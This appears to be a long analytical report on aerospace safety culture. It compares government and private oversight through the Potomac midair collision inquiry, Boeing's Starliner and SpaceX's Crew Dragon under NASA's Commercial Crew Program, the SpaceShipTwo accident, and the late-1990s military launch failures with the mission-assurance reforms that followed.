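The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (January 2026) listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route as the first part of the probable cause. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or closing part of the route. Senior managers didn't act on the proposal. The controllers then asked for "hotspot" warnings on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. FAA rules also required a yearly review of the route, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

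In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the investigator Price (2026) presents figures showing that the FAA's records contained the warning signs.

| Encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet | 66 a month |
| Within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
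| Close calls that pilots or controllers reported | More than 18 a year |

(The figures come from different systems and overlapping periods.)

There were about 67 encounters within 500 feet a year, several times the number of reports. Nobody was using the position data to count these encounters, and reports alone would have made the risk look much smaller. Half of the helicopters on the route flew above its altitude limit at least once. An automatic FAA system produced 874 alerts for the area over three years, and reviewers classed none of them as a near collision.

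The Army and the FAA failed in different ways. Army crews said they felt comfortable raising concerns with their officers, but pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. The brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who spent only half their time on flight safety. Airlines typically employ several people who work only on flight safety. The Army also had no program for analysing flight data from its helicopters, although British airlines had started analysing theirs about fifty years earlier. There was a defence mandate for such a program, but no funding.

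The FAA's controllers at this airport reported problems about 40 times a year and said they felt comfortable doing so. The failure lay with the managers who received these warnings. Some air traffic staff feared retaliation, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. At the hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers were influencing the answers.

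The airline also missed the risk, even though it had the safety management system that the FAA requires. It had access to its own pilots' reports but not to the FAA's position data. The FAA expects airlines to share hazards with outsiders who could help fix them, but it did not ask the same of air traffic facilities in its own guidance. This makes it hard to treat the private airline as a model. Its safety program was more developed than the Army's, mostly because a regulator required it, and it still depended on data that the state held.

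The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. It asked the Army to separate flight safety from occupational health and to monitor flight data. It also called for an independent review of safety culture in the FAA's air traffic branch. The FAA had already closed the route near the airport, and in December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency.

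### How good the state's safety culture was to begin with

The inquiries only partly support the idea that state programs start with a good safety culture and firms then erode it. The Columbia board admired much about NASA in the Apollo years, when engineers tested extensively and had enough experience of their own to judge a contractor's work. But the Apollo 1 fire happened in those years. The board also thought that the moon landings had convinced NASA's staff that they worked in a "perfect place", which made them reject outside criticism for decades.

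NASA's funding also fell, from almost 4 percent of the federal budget at its peak in the 1960s to around 1 percent or less from the 1970s onwards. The British ministry's decline also followed a drive to cut costs, while the RAF remained under state ownership. Both cases fit Rasmussen's drift theory better than a theory based on ownership. By contrast, the Army's helicopter units never had some of the practices that airlines had used for years, so they had no early high standard to lose.

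To be fair, a comparison should therefore use the state program as it was just before the handover. If SpaceX or United Space Alliance were compared with NASA in 1969, almost any successor, and even NASA itself in 1986, would look careless by the same standard.

### Hindsight and the appeal of "culture"

Investigators know that an accident happened, which makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Near Reagan National, airplanes and helicopters came within a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024 without colliding. A manager in 2024 could have read that figure as a sign of serious danger or as proof that pilots were good at avoiding each other. Choosing between those readings would have required the same figures for other busy airports. The NTSB found that no standard measure existed for comparing airports,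 and it asked the FAA to create one and publish the results.

Columbia shows how chance can look like decline. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, estimated that each shuttle flight had a 97 to 99 percent chance of success. Take 98 percent. NASA flew 88 missions from its return to flight in 1988 up to and including Columbia's last, so the chance of losing at least one shuttle was

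1 − 0.98⁸⁸ ≈ 0.83.

NASA would probably have lost a shuttle even if its safety practices had never got worse. It lost two in 113 flights, a success rate very close to 98 percent. The staff cuts and the contract may well have added to the risk, but the accident by itself is weak evidence that they did.

Inquiries also look only at organisations that had an accident. If investigators had spent a year inside an airline with no accidents, they might have found ignored memos and anxious staff there too. The Boeing panel partly avoided this problem, since Congress told it to examine the company as a whole instead of one crash. But it studied no other manufacturer, so its findings can't show whether Airbus employees would have given similar answers.

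NASA had completed 87 missions in a row under the same culture that the Columbia board condemned, so "culture" can seem to explain success as easily as failure. The board's agreement with Vaughan's theory is also weaker evidence than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares Columbia with Challenger, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The report therefore applies her theory more than it tests it independently.

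The most reliable findings are those an auditor could have made before the accident. In 1990 an auditor could have seen that NASA's safety office lacked the authority the Rogers commission had asked for. BAE's own reports listed the Nimrod's open hazards, and an auditor could have found out by phone whether anyone had reviewed the helicopter route that year.

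## Commercial human spaceflight with and without NASA as the customer

NASA's Commercial Crew Program makes it possible to compare one firm with another, which accident inquiries seldom do. In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and held both to the same safety requirements. Boeing, which had built part of the Saturn V moon rocket, was to receive $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule, and SpaceX, founded in 2002, $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon.

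| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated price per seat in 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| Rocket | Atlas V, from a joint venture with Lockheed Martin | Falcon 9, its own |
| First uncrewed flight to orbit | December 2019, did not reach the station | March 2019, docked and returned |
| First flight with astronauts | June 2024, capsule returned without them | May 2020, returned with them |
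| Regular missions for NASA by June 2026 | 0 | 12 |

Two companies are a very small sample, and they differ in many ways. But they had the same customer, requirements and type of contract, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

### Certifying a capsule that NASA does not own

NASA's main power over the two companies is that it can refuse to certify their capsules. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, describes the certification process.

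1. NASA sets requirements. It published them in December 2011, basing them on those for earlier vehicles such as the shuttle, and left the design to the companies.
2. The company submits a plan for proving that its system meets them.
3. The company writes a report on each hazard, covering its causes and the controls on it. A NASA board approves the report or sends it back. If the design can't meet a requirement, the company asks for a variance, which is permission to depart from it.
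4. For each requirement, the company files a verification closure notice with evidence from a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration. NASA decides whether the evidence is good enough.
5. Before astronauts fly, NASA reviews the finished design and then the readiness of the particular flight.
6. After a test flight with astronauts, NASA decides whether to certify the system for regular use.

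Variances can cover serious matters. Boeing's system for separating the capsule from its rocket had no backup, which NASA's rules normally forbid. NASA granted a variance after deciding that Boeing had chosen the best available design.

The companies finished much of the hazard analysis late. By June 2016 they had submitted 172 hazard reports, and NASA had tentatively approved 105. NASA aimed to review each report within eight weeks, but the companies said reviews could take six months. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, warned that design work was going ahead without completed analyses. A company that discovers a hazard after it has built a part will be tempted to ask for a variance rather than redesign the part.

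Underfunding was part of the cause. The panel calculated that Congress gave the program 57 percent of what it requested for 2011 to 2013, which left the designs less mature than they should have been. NASA was also short of reviewers. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), Boeing's first uncrewed flight alone required 597 closure notices. The program had about 360 employees for both companies, only slightly more than it had planned for one.

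### The 1-in-270 limit

The contracts also limit the estimated chance of losing a crew to 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. "Losing a crew" means at least one person dies or is permanently disabled. Engineers estimate this chance by combining the probabilities of known failures, including strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris while the capsule is docked.

NASA did not apply the limit consistently. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* reports that the program used 1 in 270, the agency's safety chief used 1 in 200, and the certification review used 1 in 150. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked NASA to settle how much risk it would tolerate. According to GAO, NASA later documented that both companies had met the 1-in-270 requirement, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

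Four months after the estimated risk of Boeing's Starliner met the limit, a coding error made the spacecraft fire its thrusters at the wrong time on its first flight, and it used too much fuel to reach the station. The estimate could not include an error that nobody knew about. The 2019 audit had already noted that the shuttle's risk estimates were often far too low because engineers can't identify every hazard during design.

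Crew Dragon's record can't confirm the figure either. Counting its test flight and private missions, it had carried people about 20 times by mid-2026 without losing anyone. A capsule that exactly met the limit would manage 20 safe flights in a row with a probability of

(269/270)²⁰ ≈ 0.93.

The shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights. A capsule with the same loss rate would have about a 74 percent chance of completing 20 flights without losing a crew, so Crew Dragon's flights so far are weak evidence that it is safer than the shuttle. The case for its safety has to rest mainly on its design, which includes a system for escaping from a failing rocket, and on its tests.

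### Starliner's flight with two astronauts

Starliner's second attempt at an uncrewed flight also went badly. Stuck valves stopped a launch in 2021, and when the capsule flew in May 2022, three of its thrusters failed on the way to the station. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for.

According to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, quoted in Aerospace America, the inquiries into these problems often stopped before reaching the root cause, and sometimes accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA had increased its supervision of Boeing after the 2019 flight, planning more software audits and placing its own staff with Boeing's programmers, according to a NASA update at the time. But much of that effort went into the software that had just failed, and the thrusters remained a problem. A later NASA investigation,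 which The Space Review's *We failed them* describes in detail, found that NASA accepted the thruster risk for the flight with astronauts "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 for a stay of about eight days. As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand while controllers test-fired the failed thrusters. Four recovered, which was enough to dock. The investigators later agreed with the decision to continue to the station, because backing away or heading straight home might have made the thruster problem worse.

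Helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, was also leaking from seven of the eight manifolds in the service module, the section behind the capsule. Engineers spent about two months on tests and analysis but could not quantify the chance that more thrusters would fail during the return. NASA brought Starliner back without its crew in September. On the way down, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one thruster to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after about nine months in space.

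### Two accounts of the same meetings

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA's handling of the Starliner flight as "rooted in a strong safety culture". Panel members had watched some of the readiness meetings. The panel thought NASA had demanded proof that Starliner was safe rather than making dissenters prove that it was dangerous. It also thought NASA had properly listened to the engineers with technical authority.

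The following month, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to working engineers, and heard a very different account. Some felt that NASA had been expected to show Starliner was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that the Challenger commission had criticised. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill", and another recalled yelling in meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided how the crew would return.

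The panel and the investigators agree that NASA eventually made the right decision, but disagree about how hard it was to argue for it. People may behave better in front of outside observers, and the investigators asked far more people about their experience. Although those interviews took place after a bad flight, when everyone knew the doubters had been right, the investigation's account still seems more reliable on this point because many witnesses raised the conduct of the meetings without prompting.

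The panel could not tell how Boeing's mission meetings related to a NASA board that then asked for more analysis. It also did not understand why the backup requirement for the crew capsule's thrusters had been waived, apparently without flight or test data to justify the waiver. The thruster that failed during the return was one of those covered by the waiver.

NASA released the investigation's findings on 19 February 2026, in a report that runs to 311 pages, according to Michigan Public (2026). It names three root causes:

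- NASA's hands-off contract left it without enough knowledge of a capsule that it was accepting as a service while the company was still developing it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate. It relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, and the thrusters ended up working outside the conditions they had qualified for.
- The program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk to get them.

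None of these is the physical cause of the thruster failures, which engineers were still working on.

The third cause was that managers feared losing one of the two providers, which gave them a motive to judge it leniently. NASA had good reason to want two capsules, and the second provider did bring the astronauts home, but the benefit depends on each capsule being safe. The schedule added to the pressure on managers. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date, so there never seemed to be time for a redesign.

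Isaacman blamed leaders "right up to the administrator of NASA", who in 2024 was Bill Nelson. Some caution about his presentation is reasonable, because he was criticising the previous leadership and had flown on Crew Dragon twice as a private astronaut. But the team finished its report in November 2025, a month before he took office.

### Why the mishap took 21 months to classify

A Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, covers losses of $2 million or more and unexpected departures from controlled flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Starliner appeared to meet both tests on its way to the station, and the flight's problems eventually cost NASA about $200 million. But NASA did not declare a mishap until it released the report.

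Sources give different reasons for the delay. In a letter to NASA staff quoted by EarthSky, Isaacman wrote that concern for the Starliner program's reputation influenced the decision. The NASA Office of Inspector General's June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, put the delay at 21 months and attributed it to ambiguous rules. Both explanations can be true, because ambiguous rules let managers put off a classification they don't want.

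According to SpaceQ, the advisory panel's 2025 report, which came out six days after the investigation, found that the delay had weakened NASA's ability to learn from the flight and confused staff at NASA and Boeing about who owned the risk and who could make decisions. The failure was in what senior managers agreed to call an incident that everyone knew about, whereas incident reporting usually fails because junior staff are afraid to report.

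The panel traced the confusion partly to the contracts, saying that NASA's responsibility for astronauts was "at times at odds" with the mentality of buying a service. Boeing had also lacked a full ground rig for testing hardware and software together before the flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) notes that the panel found the contract structure had affected both Starliner and Dragon, including how many engineers worked on them and how their designs were verified. The panel wanted NASA to choose contracts that preserve its technical insight and oversight, and to keep technical authority independent of cost and schedule.

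NASA may find that harder with fewer people. The panel expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The panel also judged that NASA could not carry out its planned Artemis III moon landing with adequate safety margins, because the mission would try too many new things at once. NASA announced changes to Artemis two days later, though Isaacman said the agency had been discussing them for some time.

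### Confidence in an experienced contractor

The 2026 audit's main finding about Boeing is that NASA initially trusted the company too much, because Boeing had long experience of spaceflight and was using components that had flown before. NASA therefore accepted unrealistic schedules. It also had a limited contractual right to Boeing's data from flight-simulator training but did not use that right, so it never fully analysed failures in the simulations.

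*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations. These include clearer rules for classifying mishaps, access to companies' simulator tests, and no further payments for later Starliner missions until NASA has certified the capsule. The auditors questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing.

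Boeing responded to the investigation by saying it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes across the team", and it did not publicly dispute the findings. By June 2026, both NASA and Boeing showed some evidence of change. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports new leaders at both, clearer roles during missions, and Boeing mission managers working directly with NASA's. They had resolved 22 of 28 in-flight anomalies, but overheating around the thrusters was still delaying the next flight.

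That flight will carry only cargo, and it had no date. NASA has cut its firm order from Boeing from six missions to four and is buying six more from SpaceX. The audit expected certification in 2027 at the earliest, three years before NASA plans to retire the station. Boeing had by then lost more than $2 billion on Starliner, so the fixed price spared taxpayers much of the overrun, but the astronauts were still exposed to the thruster fault.

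### Crew Dragon's failures before it carried anyone

SpaceX had three explosions on the way to its first flight with astronauts.

In June 2015 a Falcon 9 broke up while carrying cargo to the station, destroying $118 million of NASA's supplies. SpaceX concluded that a strut holding a helium tank had snapped. NASA's reviewers thought this was credible but suggested other possible causes, and they criticised SpaceX for using an industrial-grade part in a critical place without enough testing. For cargo missions, NASA had required hazard reports only for the cargo and for the part of the flight near the station. Its rules for crewed flights also covered the launch.

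In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling. The likely cause was a helium tank that buckled under a new procedure for loading very cold oxygen. SpaceX redesigned the tanks and changed the procedure. The accident intensified a dispute over SpaceX's plan to fuel the rocket after the astronauts had boarded, which NASA had not done on the shuttle. NASA eventually allowed it, partly because the capsule's escape system would be armed during fuelling.

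The third explosion destroyed a Crew Dragon in April 2019 while SpaceX was testing its escape engines on the ground. The capsule had returned from the station a month earlier. Liquid had leaked into a line, and the system ignited when it was pressurised. SpaceX replaced the leaky valves with seals that burst only when needed. In January 2020 it tested the escape system on a Falcon 9 in flight, destroying the rocket. Boeing tested its system from the ground and relied on analysis for an escape during flight.

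The parachute work is the clearest example of what NASA and the companies each contributed. SpaceX originally planned to land Crew Dragon on its engines and chose lighter, weaker parachutes because they were only a backup. When it abandoned the engine landing, the capsule had to rely on parachutes alone. In an April 2019 drop test, three parachutes failed and the test load was lost. Instruments SpaceX had developed showed that the load on a parachute could be spread unevenly, a problem that also affected Boeing's design and the rest of the industry. NASA's engineers wanted more drop tests than either company had planned. Both companies eventually agreed, and NASA paid extra for the work.

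SpaceX's measurements revealed the problem, and NASA insisted on further tests and paid for them. A fixed-price contract by itself gives a company a reason to stop testing once it believes it can satisfy the customer. The 2019 audit found that both companies kept lean workforces and were reluctant to make expensive design changes.

In 2024 one of Crew Dragon's main parachutes opened late while it was bringing astronauts home, and the Falcon 9's upper stage malfunctioned on two missions, one of them just after it had put astronauts in orbit. The safety panel praised SpaceX for telling NASA about every anomaly that might affect NASA astronauts, even on flights for other customers. The panel also worried that SpaceX's very high launch rate could interfere with careful judgement.

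### Why the newcomer did better

The 2026 audit suggests that NASA watched Boeing less closely than SpaceX, when Boeing needed more scrutiny. Steve Stich, the program's manager, similarly said in 2020, after Starliner's first flight, that NASA had spent more time on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods than on Boeing's traditional ones. For example, Boeing qualified its parachutes "by similarity" to earlier ones, which required fewer tests of the whole system.

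Scrutiny can't be the full explanation, though. NASA supervised Boeing more closely after 2019, but when three thrusters failed in 2022, NASA still put astronauts on the next flight.

Flight experience explains more. Crew Dragon grew out of a cargo capsule that had been flying to the station since 2012, and Falcon 9 launched satellites for many other customers, so SpaceX found several dangerous faults with nobody aboard. Starliner's rocket, the Atlas V, was also well tested, with more than 60 flights by 2016, and it did not cause the problems in 2024. Starliner itself first flew in 2019 and had flown only twice before it carried people. But flights help only if engineers follow up on what they find. The thruster problems on Starliner's 2022 flight were a clear warning, and Boeing and NASA did not resolve them.

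SpaceX also makes most of its hardware itself, while Boeing bought Starliner's thrusters from Aerojet Rocketdyne. A company that makes a part can usually change it faster and knows more about the part's limits. The investigators criticized how Boeing supervised its subcontractors, which supports this explanation. But SpaceX's own engines and tanks were involved in all three explosions, so making them in-house did not prevent serious faults.

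SpaceX and Boeing also faced different incentives under the same contract. In Hart and colleagues' model, a private owner invests too little in quality because it gets only part of the benefit. SpaceX could use an improved rocket or capsule for cargo, satellites and private passengers, so it kept more of that benefit. Boeing had almost no customers for Starliner besides NASA, and each extra test added to its loss.

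Flight experience and NASA's initial distrust of SpaceX together seem to best explain why SpaceX's and Boeing's results differed. Money does not explain the difference, since Boeing received more. The comparison does not show whether the hands-off contract was a mistake in general. That contract succeeded with a company that NASA questioned closely and that had other reasons to improve its vehicle. The panel worries that NASA cannot count on both conditions in the next program.

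### Injured workers and falling debris

NASA's certification concerns the safety of the people in the capsule much more than that of the people who build it, and SpaceX has a worse safety record with its workers than with its crews. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX sites since 2014, including crushed limbs, amputations and one death. SpaceX worker Francisco Cabada suffered a fractured skull and fell into a coma in January 2022, when part of an engine broke off during a pressure test.

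At SpaceX's site near Brownsville, Texas, the injury rate in 2022 was 4.8 per 100 workers, compared with an industry average of 0.8. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the average includes companies that assemble satellites in clean rooms, while Brownsville combined a factory with a large construction site. The rate is still high, and workers told Reuters they were under pressure to finish quickly.

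NASA said it could enforce contract terms that require an effective safety program, so its contracts partly cover worker safety. But the agency did not check worker safety nearly as closely as it checked a parachute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates worker safety, and its fines against SpaceX were small for a company of that size.

SpaceX also develops Starship, a much larger rocket, at Brownsville by building prototypes quickly and flying them until they fail. This method finds faults early and harms no astronauts, because nobody is aboard, but it can endanger other people. In January 2025 a Starship broke up over the Caribbean, forcing airliners to divert and dropping debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA licenses these launches and sets limits on the risk to the public.

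SpaceX can therefore be very careful about a Dragon crew and less careful about its welders in Texas. This fits the theory of incomplete contracts, since the company did best where a powerful customer checked the details. It also counts against treating "safety culture" as a single quality that a company either has or lacks.

### SpaceShipTwo and the missing human error

When a company sells flights to private passengers, no NASA board reviews its hazard reports. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites had built for Virgin Galactic, broke apart over California's Mojave Desert during a test flight. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was thrown clear and survived with serious injuries.

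SpaceShipTwo slows its descent by rotating its tail upward, which the company calls feathering. The crew were supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound. Alsbury unlocked it at about 0.8, a speed at which the air pushed hard enough on the tail to move it without a command from the pilots. The crew had reason to hurry because they would have to abandon the flight if the tail was still locked at 1.8.

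The NTSB found in 2015 that Scaled had failed to protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. In its hazard analysis, the company considered how pilots would respond to a broken part but assumed that trained pilots would not unlock the tail too early. A mechanical lock that stayed closed below the right speed could have prevented the accident, and Virgin Galactic later added one.

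The FAA could have caught the omission, because its rules for test permits required the analysis to cover human error. FAA staff noticed that Scaled's analysis did not fully comply, but in 2013 the agency waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked it to. Some FAA engineers told the NTSB that managers had removed questions meant for Scaled when the questions did not seem to concern public safety. But a vehicle that breaks up can also hurt people on the ground, so crew safety and public safety were not as separate as the managers assumed.

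NASA's process would have been more likely to find the gap, because NASA boards must approve the hazard reports and NASA reviewers are responsible for the crew. The Starliner case shows that this process can still miss problems.

### Informed consent and the ban on passenger-safety rules

A private passenger in the United States must give informed consent before flying. The operator must warn the passenger in writing about the known risks, the possibility of unknown risks, and the lack of government certification, and must disclose the safety record of similar vehicles. The passenger can ask questions before signing. Several states, including Florida and Texas, also limit an operator's liability toward passengers who have signed such a warning.

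Disclosure works reasonably well for risks that a passenger can understand. But a passenger had no practical way to learn from SpaceShipTwo's paperwork that its hazard analysis left out pilot error. A new vehicle also has hardly any safety record to disclose.

Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from making most rules to protect the people aboard commercial spacecraft. The FAA can still make rules about a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly did, but it made none after the SpaceShipTwo accident. In 2021 it grounded Virgin Galactic for several weeks after a flight carrying the company's founder, Richard Branson, strayed from its assigned airspace. The FAA's legal concern was the danger to other aircraft.

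Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 1 January 2028. The FAA has published recommended practices for protecting people on board, but companies do not have to follow them. In a 2023 study for the FAA, the RAND Corporation recommended that Congress let the ban expire.

Private passengers on Crew Dragon are better protected than the law requires, because they fly in a capsule that NASA has certified for its own astronauts. But the certification does not cover everything they do. In 2024, for example, Jared Isaacman and three others flew a private mission on which SpaceX tested new spacesuits and opened the capsule to the vacuum of space.

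Companies argue that they have flown too few people, in vehicles that differ too much, for the government to know what good rules would look like. This is a fair objection to rules about particular designs, which might commit companies to a poor solution, but a weaker one to requiring an outside review of each company's hazard analysis. NASA already carries out such reviews for Starliner and Crew Dragon, which have very different designs.

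## Before-and-after cases in which control changed hands

Boeing and SpaceX differed in too many ways for a comparison of their results to isolate the effect of NASA's supervision. Studying one activity before and after a change of control avoids part of that problem, because the task stays the same and often the equipment does too. American military launches, air mail and airport screening all went through such a change, but in each case something else changed at about the same time.

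### Five launch failures in ten months

Between August 1998 and May 1999, American rockets failed five times in 25 launches, by Kennedy's count.

| Date | Rocket | Customer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Titan IV | Government | A short circuit reset the guidance system, and the rocket pitched over and broke up |
| August 1998 | Delta III | Commercial | Engineers had made wrong assumptions about how the rocket would move in flight |
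| April 1999 | Titan IV | Government | Tape around a connector stopped the upper stage from separating properly |
| April 1999 | Titan IV | Government | Someone entered a wrong number in the upper stage's guidance program |
| May 1999 | Delta III | Commercial | The upper-stage engine failed |

The three Titan failures cost nearly $3 billion, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Lockheed Martin built the Titan IV. Boeing built the Delta III and the upper stage that failed to separate, so its hardware was involved in three of the five failures.

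The government had been withdrawing from the technical work for years. On earlier rockets, the Air Force had signed separate contracts with the makers of the engines, boosters and upper stages, which gave it control over each part but required a lot of staff. From the mid-1980s, it bought the Titan IV under Total System Performance Responsibility, which made one prime contractor responsible for making everything work, as The Space Review's *Battle of the Titans (part 1)* explains.

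In the 1990s the Pentagon extended this approach. It stopped the blanket use of military specifications, and Congress ordered a 15 percent cut in the staff who managed purchases, according to *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms* (Lewis, Hastings and colleagues, 2019). People called the new approach "insight, not oversight". Lewis and colleagues work for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that gives the government independent engineering advice, so their employer has an interest in the case for outside checks.

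The Air Force was also changing its own launch staff. Eleazer's *Launch failures*, a former insider's account, describes a campaign to make launches "operational", with fewer engineers and faster schedules. One commander wanted a launch site that a history major could run. An admiral complained of "too many guys in white lab coats walking around on the launch pad". The Air Force planned four Titan IV launches from Cape Canaveral in under twelve months. The first succeeded, and the next three were the failures in the table.

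Each of those three cases had a warning. The first rocket to fail had a long history of wiring problems, which staff overlooked to stay on schedule. Photographs taken before the second launch showed the tape, and data from earlier flights showed milder versions of the same fault. Simulations before the third launch revealed problems, but managers under schedule pressure ignored them. According to Eleazer, much of the production pressure came from the state customer.

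### The Broad Area Review and the split contract

Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, led the main inquiry, the Broad Area Review, which finished in November 1999. It found weak systems engineering, poor discipline in following procedures, and no single organisation responsible for tracking a rocket from its design until it delivered a satellite to orbit. The review made 19 recommendations and called for the government to be closely involved again. The government still had more than $20 billion worth of missions to fly on its existing rockets (Clinton, 1999, *Letter to the Secretary of Defense on Space Launch Failures*).

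*Mission Assurance* (Pawlikowski, 2008) describes the system that followed. Pawlikowski was then a major general and deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. One officer, the commander of the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, became responsible for certifying that each Air Force rocket and satellite was fit to fly, and the main checks came in a fixed order.

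1. Five or six months before launch, a mission readiness review decides whether to ship the satellite to the launch site.
2. One or two weeks before launch, a flight readiness review examines open technical problems, and the commander decides whether to certify.
3. The day before launch, a launch readiness review decides whether to start the countdown.
4. After the flight, the launch company and the Aerospace Corporation each analyse the data, even if the flight succeeded.

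Staff certify more than 2,000 items before a launch. Another team, which reports to the commander rather than the program office, checks whether the contractor and the program office have missed anything. The Aerospace Corporation also provides institutional memory, because its engineers can stay for most of a rocket's development, while officers rotate through the program every few years.

Pawlikowski gives one example of what these checks catch. A rocket engine bearing failed several test firings. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers concluded that the probable cause was a change to a weaker material, and that low gearbox pressure had contributed. The Air Force then screened the other engines for both problems and replaced bearings where necessary.

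The contracts for the new Atlas V and Delta IV rockets also changed. The first two rounds had been fixed-price deals on commercial terms. The third, known as "Buy 3", split the payment in two. A fixed price covered the rocket, the labour for that launch and a bonus for success. A separate cost-plus contract, which repays the company's expenses and adds a fee, covered the engineers, facilities and data sharing needed for mission assurance. The company was paid for these regardless of how many rockets it launched that year.

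Under the cost-plus contract, the company could not profit by cutting back on mission assurance, as private owners are tempted to do in Hart and colleagues' model. The contract also gave the company less reason to economise. GAO found that the Pentagon had little insight into whether it was buying too much mission assurance or too little.

### Rival explanations for the failures

Chance could explain part of the cluster. American military rockets had historically succeeded 94 to 95 percent of the time. At that rate, the probability of five or more failures in 25 launches is about 1 percent. But nobody would have ordered a review of an ordinary run of 25. The Air Force counted 777 launches since 1958, or about 31 groups of 25, and the chance that at least one group would do this badly is

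1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27.

Launches had become more reliable since the early years, so this calculation overstates how likely it was that this many failures would occur by chance. Still, the number of failures is weaker evidence of decline than the ignored warnings.

The two Delta III failures don't fit a simple before-and-after comparison because they were commercial flights of a new rocket, and its first two. Boeing commissioned its own review under Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force. According to Boeing's 1999 news release, the committee concluded that cost and schedule pressure were not factors in the company's failures. It blamed Boeing for underestimating how much harder the Delta III would be than the well-proven Delta II. It also found that two groups of design engineers had communicated badly, and that designers and factory staff had misunderstood each other about how the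 hardware was supposed to work.

Thomas Young, who chaired a panel that Lockheed Martin commissioned, said there had been "too much emphasis on [reducing] costs", and a senior executive conceded that the company might have cut corners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Finds Deep Flaws in Key Lockheed Unit* (1999). The panel also found that the division had lost experienced staff and managed its suppliers poorly.

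Both findings could be true, since they concern different companies. But Lockheed's admission is more convincing because it went against the company's interest. Boeing was trying to sell the Delta III to private customers, and Widnall had herself announced in 1994 the Air Force's drive for cheaper and more routine launches. Poor communication between engineers can also have a financial cause, if a company has cut the staff who connected them. Boeing's remedies included more independent review and engineers who would follow a part from design to post-flight analysis. These are close to what the Broad Area Review called for, even though Boeing's committee did not accept that money was the problem.

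The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) later found that cost had replaced mission success as the main concern in military space programs generally, and that the government's ability to manage them had "seriously eroded". Young chaired both this inquiry and the Lockheed panel, so the report is not independent support for the panel's findings.

Older rockets are the strongest evidence that reduced oversight does not explain every failure. The Titan 34D, which the Air Force bought in the traditional way with close control over every part, failed on 20 percent of its flights, compared with about 10 percent for the Titan IV. The Space Review attributes the 34D's record to neglect that resulted from the government's plan to replace all such rockets with the space shuttle. A commercial version of the Titan failed on one of only four flights because of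 an error in connecting the wiring to the satellite, which Eleazer thinks a government inspector would almost certainly have noticed.

### The launch record since 1999

In April 2014 the Air Force completed its 100th successful national security launch in a row, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Launch Renaissance* (2014). At the old success rate of 95 percent, the chance of such a run was

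0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement. But the count makes the record look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out research and development flights. The first Delta IV Heavy, in 2004, left its test payload in too low an orbit. In 2007 an Atlas V upper stage shut down early and left two intelligence satellites lower than planned, though their owner still called the mission a success.

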